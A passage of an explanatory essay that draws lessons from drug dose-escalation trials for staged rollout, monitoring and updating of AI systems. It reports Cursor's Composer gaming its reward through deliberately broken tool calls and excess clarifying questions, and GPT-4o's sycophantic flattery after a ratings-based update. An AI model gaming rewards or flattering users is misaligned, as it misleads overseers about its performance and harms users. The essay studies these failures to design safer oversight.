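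d'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings. Biotrial continued dosing without finding out about the first case. It didn't tell the other volunteers about the volunteer's condition or ask whether they still consented. The companies also failed to alert the medicines agency at once, and it heard only on 14 January. An expert committee, in ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), took the sixth dose as a sign that Biotrial had not suspected the drug. According to the inquiry, Biotrial had already acknowledged a possible link when the volunteer went to hospital. Nobody can know whether skipping the sixth dose would have spared the others, since they had already taken the same five doses as the volunteer who died.

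The protocol gave the staff little guidance. It limited further escalation if at least half of a group had side effects that kept them from their daily activities. In a group of eight, one volunteer's illness could not meet that threshold, however severe it was. The protocol set no threshold for events that threatened life or required hospital care, and had no rule for stopping dosing within a group. D'Autume and Duhamel concluded that the protocol complied with the regulations but did not protect the volunteers well enough.

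The committee thought the harm came from the total amount of drug. Volunteers had tolerated a single dose of 100 milligrams, and others had tolerated 200 milligrams spread over ten days. Those who went to hospital had taken 250 to 300 milligrams in five or six days, and the committee thought the drug had probably built up in their brains.

The single-dose results were misleading about this risk. After a single dose of 100 milligrams, the level of the drug in the blood halved about every ten hours. At that rate, about a fifth of a dose remains after a day, so someone taking 50 milligrams daily would never have more than about 62 milligrams in the body. But in some volunteers in the last group, blood levels were still rising at the fifth and sixth doses, so their bodies were clearing the drug more slowly. If the level had halved only every two days, they would have had about 140 milligrams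 in their bodies right after the fifth dose.

Evidence about repeated dosing also came too late to affect the choice of dose. When the companies chose 50 milligrams, they didn't yet have the blood measurements from the 20-milligram group, so they relied on those from the 10-milligram group. The committee thought the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams was too abrupt, especially because 5 milligrams already blocked almost all of the target enzyme.

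In the TGN1412 trial, waiting a few hours between volunteers would have revealed the danger. The Rennes investigators waited a day between the first two volunteers and the rest of the first single-dose group, but a one-day wait would have been too short to reveal any harm at 50 milligrams. One person would have had to start at least five days before the others.

### Milder harm that lasts

The yes-or-no definition of a DLT also leaves out a lot of harm. Suppose two doses each cause a DLT in one of six patients during the first month. At the higher dose, the other five patients have mild diarrhoea every day for a year, and three of them stop taking the drug. If the protocol doesn't count mild diarrhoea as a DLT, the 3+3 rule gives the same result for both doses, which is to escalate to the next one.

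This mattered less when patients took chemotherapy for short periods and had few alternatives. According to FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), people may take modern targeted drugs for months or years, and even mild side effects can make them stop. Companies have often still used the MTD in later trials, so the labeled dose can be higher than patients need or can tolerate.

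The FDA responded with *Project Optimus*, an initiative to change how companies choose cancer doses. It asks them to look, before the main trials, for a dose that works well and that patients can stay on. The 2024 guidance recommends randomly assigning patients to several doses and comparing how often side effects lead them to interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or stop. The FDA's *Oncology Dosing Tool Kit* also lists mild side effects and patients' own reports of their symptoms among the data to collect. The guidance isn't binding, and the comparison requires extra patients and time before approval. The FDA argues that if companies wait until after approval to compare doses, many more people may get a badly tolerated dose in the meantime.

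*Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* extends TITE-CRM to also track the time to a patient's first moderate side effect. A dose must then stay within one limit on DLTs and another on moderate toxicity, and investigators can lengthen the observation window to catch side effects that build up over several cycles.

Another approach, used in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026), gives each patient a toxicity score on a continuous scale. A patient has a DLT if the score reaches a threshold. In the paper's simulations, the threshold is 3 and scores at any one dose vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Doses with average scores of 1 and 2.5 therefore both cause almost no DLTs. A yes-or-no record would show no difference between them, but the scores show that the second is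 much closer to the threshold. The target is a DLT in one patient in ten, which occurs at an average score of 2.87.

Lee adds together 200 simple models called trees to avoid assuming a particular curve. Each tree divides the range of doses into intervals and assigns one level of toxicity to each. The sum can take almost any shape, except that average toxicity must never fall as the dose rises. The isotonic version corrects the curve after fitting it, while the monotone version builds this requirement into every tree. Both choose doses by EWOC with α set to 0.05.

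Lee compared them with three simpler models on seven simulated curves, with 100 trials of 45 patients per curve. The table covers three of the curves and the most flexible of the simpler models. It gives the average number of DLTs per trial and the average error in the final dose as a percentage of the true MTD.

| True curve | Three-parameter model | Isotonic trees | Monotone trees |
|---|---|---|---|
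| Linear | 0.20 DLTs, 1.8% error | 0.03 DLTs, 4.0% error | 0.06 DLTs, 3.2% error |
| Exponential | 3.97 DLTs, 2.2% error | 0.72 DLTs, 1.1% error | 2.24 DLTs, 1.5% error |
| Square root | 0.11 DLTs, 6.9% error | 0.03 DLTs, 9.5% error | 0.06 DLTs, 8.7% error |

One of the two tree methods had the smallest error on four of the seven curves, but no method was best on all seven. The tree methods did particularly well on the exponential curve, where toxicity rises steeply near the MTD.

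The errors were small largely because of the set-up. In every trial, the dose started at 6, could rise by at most 3.5 per cohort and could never go down. A design that ignored the patients' scores and took the largest step every time would have finished at 55, only 10% above the true MTD of 50. The method also needs each cohort's scores before it chooses the next dose, so it doesn't solve the problem of late harm. Because it still aims at a DLT rate, months of mild symptoms count only if the score includes them.

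### Updates that arrive before the harm does

An AI system can change much faster than a trial can change its dose. Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that users usually give feedback within an hour. If a harm takes a week to surface, the model will have been updated about 33 times at that rate. The developer can then restore the version before the harmful one and lose whatever the model has learned since, or keep a model built on a week of updates to the harmful version.

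TITE-CRM's weights imply that a developer learns little about delayed harm in five hours. Suppose 1,000 people start using a version at times spread evenly over five hours, and the observation window is a week. Their average follow-up is 2.5 hours, or 1.5% of the window, so together they count as about 15 finished cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one person in a hundred comes to harm, the developer needs about 300 finished cases without a harm event, which would take about 20,000 people in five hours. This assumes that the harm is equally likely to appear at any time during the week. If it always takes seven days to appear, a five-hour test can't detect it, however many people use the version.

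### A signal that rewarded the harm

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them probably made the sycophancy worse.

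OpenAI first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the bias that ratings had introduced in training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

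This was one of five major updates in about a year, so OpenAI had far more time for checks than a company that updates every five hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's later account gives no number of people harmed. The company was not measuring sycophancy before release, so it had no existing count of harm events.

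### Waiting longer and measuring harm separately

Suppose customers ask the bank's assistant whether they can pay a few days late. It can give an accurate answer, that they will owe a penalty, or a reassuring one, that it will probably be fine. With invented figures, the bank's data might look like this:

| What the bank measures | After one hour | After one month |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | Accurate answer 60%, reassuring answer 80% | The same |
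| Missed payments | None yet | Accurate answer 2%, reassuring answer 10% |

If the bank trains the assistant on ratings, the assistant will learn to reassure people. Waiting a month before each update won't help, because the ratings stay the same. Counting missed payments won't help either if the bank checks after only an hour. The bank needs a minimum observation time to catch late harm, and a measure of harm separate from ratings to catch harm from answers that users like at the time.

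A minimum observation time slows learning. If each version had to run for a week before the next one replaced it, a developer would go from about 1,750 updates a year to 52. The developer could instead test 33 versions at once, each on a separate small group, and release each one to everybody after a week. Updates would still arrive every five hours, though a week late, and 33 groups of people would be using versions that nobody had finished checking. The delay would also make the training data older. Jackson and colleagues keep their cycle short partly so that the model learns from data it has just produced, because older data make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far.

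How quickly a separate harm measure gives results depends on what it measures. A developer can run some tests before anyone uses the new version, such as the sycophancy tests that OpenAI decided to add to its release process. But these tests cover only harms that somebody has thought of. Records of what happened to people, such as missed payments, can reveal other harms, but the bank has to wait for the payments to fall due. It could keep releasing updates while it waits, but it would have to accept that the assistant may be harming customers.

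Harm that builds up is harder still to detect. Someone who talks to an assistant every day for a month while it changes every five hours will meet about 30 different versions. If that person gradually becomes dependent on it, the developer can't attribute the harm to any one version. The developer could look for such effects by keeping some users on a fixed version for months and comparing them with people who get every update. But the first group would miss the improvements, and if the second group fared worse, the developer would learn only that the updates as a whole had done harm. Most of those versions would have gone out of use months earlier.

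## What can be raised in steps in a deployed AI system

A trial raises the dose in steps. A developer first has to decide what to raise, and three settings are plausible: the share of users who get a new version, the system's autonomy (how much it may do before a person checks), and the size of the change from a version that people have already tested. For the bank's assistant, they might work like this:

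| What goes up | Cohort | Harm event | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | The customers who most recently got the new version | A missed payment after a wrong answer | Some customers get the old version back |
| Autonomy | A batch of conversations with the same amount of checking | A missed payment, with a separate count of dangerous drafts that staff stop | Staff approve every answer before the customer sees it |
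| Size of change | The first customers to use the new version | A missed payment after a wrong answer from the new version | The bank restores the tested version or makes the next update smaller |

The share of users who get a new version determines how many people a bad one can reach before the bank notices. Raising autonomy in steps has an advantage over raising a drug dose, because while staff still approve every answer, the bank can count the dangerous drafts they stop and learn from errors that harmed no one. In a drug trial, investigators see a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) only when a patient has one.

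The size of a change needs a measure. The bank could run both versions on the same recorded questions and count how often they would do something different for the customer, ignoring differences in wording. That gives a simple bound:

new harm rate ≤ old harm rate + share of conversations in which the versions differ

If an updated version of the assistant does the same thing as the tested version in 98% of conversations, its harm rate can be at most two percentage points higher, even if every changed answer does harm. Harm can't rise by more than one point for each point of change, whatever happens inside the model, and this is the limit on slope that Wang and colleagues' algorithm needed. If the tested version harms 1% of customers and the limit is 3%, an update may change what the assistant does in up to 2% of conversations.

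The bound holds only if the recorded questions resemble live ones and the effect of an answer doesn't depend on earlier conversations. Small changes also add up, so after fifty updates that each change 2% of conversations, the latest version could differ from the first in every conversation.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor takes a step of this kind with its Composer model several times a day. The company first used live learning on another of its models, Tab. Jackson and colleagues described how it works for Composer in March 2026. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and produces a new checkpoint. The company then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, using a set of tests that includes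 its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the results are good.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error. Differences this small take a lot of data to detect. If 10% of requests normally led to a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% fall would lower that to about 9.7%, and an ordinary test would need about 140,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A popular coding tool can collect that many, but a harm that affects one user in ten thousand would be much harder to detect.

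### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues report a problem in training Cursor's model Composer, which has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose Composer succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks, and each success scores 1 and each failure −1, for an average of 0.2. Cursor originally discarded tasks with broken calls, so if Composer made a broken call on 20 of the tasks it would have failed, the average would rise to 0.5, though no user would be better off. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Its original rule made the model look better, whereas the fimepinostat investigators left only patients who had no DLT out of their count, which could only make the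 drug look worse.

The second exploit was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of those questions were probably useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with an edit would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

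A count of harmful edits would not have shown this problem. The count might even have fallen as the problem got worse, just as a drug that nobody takes causes no DLTs. A developer who limits harm therefore also has to track whether the system still does its job.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live learning but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to get something done will object. That is fair when users can see the failure, as programmers usually can. User objections didn't protect OpenAI with GPT-4o, because the users who got flattering answers seemed to like them.

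### Which trial safeguards Cursor has

Cursor tests each checkpoint and releases it only if it passes. It has used a control group, monitors the model's behaviour in use, and has changed the reward when that behaviour went wrong. These practices resemble the animal tests, comparison arms and safety monitoring used in drug development.

Jackson and colleagues don't mention a definition of a harm event, a small first group for each new checkpoint, a limit on how much a checkpoint may differ from the previous one, a waiting period for late harm, a ceiling on total harm, or anyone outside the company who can stop the process. Cursor may have some of these but not have written about them.

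The gaps matter less for a coding assistant than they would for a bank, because a programmer oversees Composer and can reject a bad edit. But Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. They think feedback will then be clearer because each piece will cover a complete result, but there would be fewer pieces. Cursor would be giving the model more autonomy between checks while learning about its mistakes later.

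### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is raising an AI system's autonomy separately. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which a system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

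The pilot is not online learning. Its phases change how closely doctors check the system, and the schedule doesn't have the system learn from one patient before it deals with the next. The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal decision before it goes to the pharmacy.
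2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Reports differ on whether the threshold of 250 refers to patients or renewal decisions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as 250 patients, while Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that it was 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. Under the signed agreement, the 250 are patients, counted across all drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

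The new rule is much safer. Under the old rule, most of the first 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure tablets, and blood thinners would then have moved up with hardly any evidence about them. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners and psychiatric drugs. If the new groups are the same nine classes, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions before all nine can move up.

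### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the decisions to pass a case on and thought the rest were overcautious.

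The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the state has since started an independent review. A second doctor looked at the cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which is a generous count because one approval is enough. Even at that rate, if each of the 1,000 patients in the second phase made one request, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and in about 22 of them neither doctor would have been satisfied with the information the system had gathered.

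The doctors also judged each case from the information the system had collected, so they could miss a new symptom if the system failed to ask about it. Agreement at the time of renewal doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since some side effects take longer than 90 days to appear. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident. That is reassuring but weak evidence about rare harm. Even if doctors fully followed 250 patients and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2% (one-sided 95% bound).

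### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

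The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

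The reply is persuasive about the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the second should begin. The agreement lists benchmarks for moving between phases, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but gives no pass mark for any of them. In a later description of its pilots, though, the state refers to numeric agreement rates and says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". A published pass mark would let the board check whether 91% is good enough. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board to ask for strong safeguards.

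Doctronic has moved more slowly than it hoped. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every refill and that the company expected full automation soon. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had formed a working group with the board. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the state would decide whether to extend it.

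Utah has approved more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to new patients. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatments that people approved beforehand, which limits the damage from a wrong choice at every level of autonomy.

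### Promotion by correction rate

Utah moves a whole group of drugs up at once, after a fixed number of cases. In June, Weber and Taneja (2026) proposed a more continuous scheme in *The Digital Apprentice*. An AI agent first watches a professional at work, then writes drafts that have no outside effect, then writes drafts for approval, and finally acts alone. The agent has a separate level for each skill, so it might send routine emails by itself but still need approval for contracts.

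The scheme's main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. After the watching stage, which ends when a person approves, a skill moves up only if it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It is also at or below a fixed threshold.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, if a reliable one exists.
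- A person authorises the promotion.

A skill drops a level automatically if the correction rate rises above a second threshold or the agent encounters cases too different from those it has learned from. It makes sense to require authorisation only for promotion, because a mistaken promotion can hurt people, which is worse than the inconvenience of a mistaken demotion.

The first condition adds little. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 3% and each window has 100 outputs, the latest window will by chance have fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 42% of the time. An agent that has never needed a correction can't meet the condition, because its rate can't fall below zero.

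Weber and Taneja themselves point out a worse problem. A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Suppose 10% of the drafts are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors corrects 9% of the drafts. After a few dull weeks, the same reviewer catches only 20% of the errors and corrects 2% of the drafts. The agent appears to make about a quarter as many mistakes although it hasn't improved, and it could be promoted just when the reviewer is missing most of its errors.

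Their remedy is to monitor the reviewers with seeded checks, periodically giving them drafts that contain known errors. If a reviewer catches 4 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 20%. Dividing the 2% correction rate by 20% gives an estimated true error rate of 10%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors, but it is enough to show that the 2% can't be trusted.

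Once an agent acts alone, people step in only when something unusual happens, so corrections become rare whether or not the agent makes mistakes. The automatic demotion then depends mostly on the quality check and the test for unfamiliar cases. A developer could keep the correction rate meaningful by having people review a random sample at every level, as Utah plans to do.

Weber and Taneja haven't tested the promotion rule. Their small demonstration showed that changing the method could restore quality after the topic shifted. It used 40 to 60 prompts per comparison, with another AI model as the judge, and included no promotions, demotions or inattentive reviewers.

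### Approving one update after another

Promotion rules depend on the agent staying the same during the trial, or at least on people knowing when it changes. Doctronic's agreement mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into training, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The review schedule has no rule for restarting the count after a change, so the 250 cases could come from several versions. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny.

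Checking each update against the one before it doesn't fully solve this. Suppose 2% of the bank's customers miss a payment, and the bank accepts any update that raises this rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty updates could each pass and together double the rate to 4%. At one update every five hours, that would take about four days.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline biocreep. It happens when each new drug in a series is slightly worse than the last but still counts as "not inferior". Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied the problem for medical software in a 2021 paper on approval policies. In their simulations, simple policies regularly led to this decline. Policies that limited the rate of bad approvals prevented it and still let most useful updates through, though the guarantee assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same.

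It would be better for the bank to compare each update with both the original version and the best version so far. Comparing only with the original would limit the total decline to 0.1 points, but if the assistant had improved to 1%, an update that took it back to 2% would pass.

Each comparison would need about 240,000 customers per group to rule out an increase of 0.1 points with 95% confidence and have an 80% chance of passing an update that is just as good as the old version. No bank could run a comparison that large every five hours, so frequent updates have to be small enough that the bank can rely mainly on the bound on changed answers.

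Under the FDA's predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to its medical software, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This resembles the FDA's demand that the OVI-117 investigators list every dose level in the protocol. The plan works well for foreseeable changes, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new machine. It is harder to write one for a model that learns from users' reactions, because the model can change in ways nobody chose, as Composer did when it learned to ask more questions.

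Whether these rules apply to Doctronic is unsettled. The company considers its system part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Simulation before the first exposure

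All of these schemes begin with real people, even if only a few. Jared Joselowitz, an engineer at the medical AI company Ufonia, thinks simulated patients should come first. His *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026) describes how Ufonia tests Dora, a voice assistant that phones patients before and after operations and has made about 200,000 clinical calls in Britain. A staged release isn't enough protection here, because if Dora tells a patient to ignore sudden vision loss, restoring the old version won't take back the advice.

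Ufonia therefore uses another AI model to simulate the patient. Clinicians define hazards, such as Dora missing a report of severe pain, and the simulated conversations are designed to trigger them. A third model checks each conversation for these hazards. This lets the company test Dora on thousands of rare, dangerous cases. If one patient in 10,000 reports sudden vision loss, a first cohort of 500 real patients will probably include no such case, so it wouldn't show how Dora handles one.

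In a test with 240 artificial conversations, 160 of which contained a hazard, the judging model caught 99.9% of the hazards. Its overall accuracy score (an F1 of 0.96) implies that it also flagged about 13 of the 80 safe conversations. That balance is sensible for testing, where a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time, but it would be awkward in live use. At that rate, if one call in a thousand were hazardous, 10,000 calls would produce 10 real alarms and about 1,600 false ones.

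Ufonia also asked people to compare simulated patients with real ones, and in three of four sets of conversations, most of them thought the simulated patient was more realistic. This shows that the model can sound like a patient, but not that it does everything patients do. Jackson and colleagues' main reason for learning from live use is that users are much harder to simulate than computers.

Simulation also covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. When Dora moved to voice, patients could interrupt halfway through a safety warning, and a weaker model might answer the new question and never finish the warning. Ufonia could test for this once it had added interruptions to the list of hazards. Tests on simulated patients can fail to reveal a hazard, as the monkey tests of TGN1412 did.

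Joselowitz accepts these limits. Simulation comes first, then tests with users, then real patients with clinicians involved throughout, and only then monitored use with more independence as evidence builds up. Ufonia also uses data from real calls to improve Dora's instructions, and every revised set must pass the simulation before it is used. If a revision fails, the team improves the data and tries again. Repeated attempts raise the risk that a bad revision will pass by chance. If each bad revision has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass, assuming the attempts are independent. Keeping some simulated cases hidden until the final test would reduce this risk.

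### An illustrative schedule

The bank could combine these ideas. The schedule below is only an illustration. It uses invented figures, and nobody has tested it.

Before starting, the bank defines a harm event as a penalty that a customer owes because of a wrong answer from the assistant. It follows every customer for five weeks, until the payment has fallen due. It sets a harm budget of 20 harm events for the whole programme, and good results don't add to it. The bank ends the experiment and staff take over again once it has recorded 15 harm events, which leaves room for five more that surface late.

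After the assistant passes its simulated tests, the bank raises its freedom in three levels:

1. **Drafts.** Staff approve every answer for 300 customers. The bank plants 30 wrong drafts among them, and its software blocks these even if staff approve them. Staff have to catch at least 27. If they do, and no more than 1% of the genuine drafts are dangerous, the assistant moves up.
2. **Direct answers.** The assistant answers customers itself, in groups of increasing size. The bank doesn't change the model.
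3. **Updates.** The bank allows the assistant to learn, but each new version has to stay close to the last one that completed its five weeks.

If nobody came to harm at the first level, the first group at the second level has 20 customers. Even if the assistant harmed all of them, the total would stay within the budget. After that, the bank sizes each group with a formula:

largest next group = (half the remaining budget) / (pessimistic harm rate)

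The pessimistic rate is the one-sided 95% upper bound from all customers so far at this level. One possible run looks like this, with group sizes rounded down to the nearest ten:

| Group | Customers | Harm events | Budget left | Pessimistic harm rate | Largest next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 13.9% | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 3.3% | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 2 | 18 | 1.6% | 560 |
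| 4 | 560 | 3 | 15 | 1.1% | 670 |
| 5 | 670 | 3 | 12 | 0.9% | 670 |

The groups grow quickly at first because the bank is learning that harm is rare. They later stop growing because each harmed customer brings the bank closer to its limit of 15. By the end of the fifth group, 25 weeks have passed and eight of 1,620 customers, or about 0.5%, have owed a penalty. At that rate the bank would reach its limit after about 3,000 customers. It would then have to make the assistant safer or openly decide to accept more harm.

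Using only half the remaining budget leaves room for bad luck. If the budget has 12 harm events left and six are expected, the chance of more than 12 is about 0.9%, assuming customers' risks are independent. Li and colleagues size the groups in their phased release in a similar way.

The bank also needs a rule for stepping down before the budget is nearly gone. It returns to drafts if, starting from a uniform prior, there is more than a 95% probability that the harm rate is above 1%. In this run, 1 harm event among the first 20 customers, 3 among the first 90 or 7 among the first 390 would trigger the rule. If the true rate were 5%, the bank would step down after the first or second group 89% of the time, and those two groups would include only 2.3 harm events on average. If the true rate were an acceptable 0.5%, the bank would still step down after the first group about 10% of the time.

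At the third level, the bank adds the share of changed answers to the pessimistic harm rate, so the more answers an update changes, the smaller the next group must be. If an update changes what the assistant does in 1% of conversations, the rate after the fifth group rises from 0.9% to 1.9%, and the next group can have only 310 customers instead of 670.

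## Where the assumptions of dose-finding fail for learning systems

The bank's schedule treats drafts, direct answers and updates as if they were three doses of one drug. In medicine, raising and lowering doses this way relies on assumptions so ordinary that trial protocols rarely mention them, and a learning system can break all of them. Most of these failures have at least a partial fix, but careful escalation is the wrong method for harms that are both very rare and very serious.

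### Stepping down may not reduce harm

When too many patients have a DLT, investigators lower the dose because they expect a lower dose to be less toxic. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* gives a strict version of this assumption: a patient who has a DLT at one dose would also have had one at any higher dose. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the average risk rises with dose. Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, fitted curves to the results in 115 papers on cancer dose-finding trials. The curves could rise, fall or stay flat. The results supported the assumption that toxicity rises with dose for most kinds of treatment, but there was very little evidence that benefit also rises.

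Giving an AI system more autonomy doesn't raise the risk of harm as predictably as raising a drug's dose does. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have it ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a switch to a mode in which an automatic checker reviews the actions instead. The company had hired 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each person's permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

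Data from real use showed the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker, because the sessions weren't a random sample and the two modes may have attracted different users and tasks. Anthropic also sells the product. Still, a developer who ranked the modes by autonomy alone might respond to a rise in harm by stepping down to manual approval, and so increase the danger.

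Adding users can also break the assumption. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the bank's staff can find and correct 100 wrong answers a day before they do damage. Nobody is harmed at 10,000 customers a day, so results at that level would not reveal that about 100 customers a day would be harmed at 20,000.

Groups of AI agents can have size thresholds at which their behaviour changes. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, choose one of two words, and score points if they matched. With one pair of words, single agents running Meta's Llama model leaned towards the first word, but groups of six or more leaned towards the second. For some other models and words, the result became completely predictable only in groups of around 10,000. The experiment measured word choice, not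 harm, but it shows that tests on a small group can be misleading about a larger one. To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how a model responds to each possible history and used those records in place of live agents, which takes far less computation than running thousands of them. A developer could use the same method to look for thresholds before exposing anyone to the system.

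Cancer researchers have methods for cases where they don't know which option is more toxic, as can happen when they combine two drugs and raise the dose of one while lowering the other. With three doses of one drug and two of the other, the six combinations have five possible orderings by toxicity. An older method picks the most likely ordering and ignores the rest. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* (Kovačević, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead averages over all the possible orderings.

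Suppose one ordering has a 55% probability and puts the risk of some combination at 10%, while the other has a 45% probability and puts it at 40%. The older method uses only the more probable ordering, so it estimates the risk at 10%. If one more result reverses the two probabilities, its estimate jumps to 40%. An average weighted by probability rises only from 23.5% to 26.5%. In simulations, averaging made trials safer and more accurate. The bank could use averaging to compare five-day postponements that nobody checks with ten-day ones that staff approve. It should also measure in advance the harm at any level it might retreat to.

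### Old results about a new version

A patient who took a drug in March and another who took it in June can count towards the same rate of dose-limiting toxicity, because the drug hasn't changed. The continual reassessment method depends heavily on pooling results in this way. When a bank updates its AI assistant, the old results come from a system that customers no longer use.

One repair is to discount them. In this invented example, the bank halves the weight of every earlier result each time it releases a new version:

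| Version | Customers | Harm events | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 400 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 400 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 400 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 400 | 10 | 1 |

If all the results count equally, there are 16 harm events among 2,000 customers, a rate of 0.8%. That is below the bank's limit of 1%, so version 5 stays in use. With the weights, the totals are 11.25 harm events among 775 customers, a rate of 1.5%, so the bank steps down. Version 5 on its own has a rate of 2.5%.

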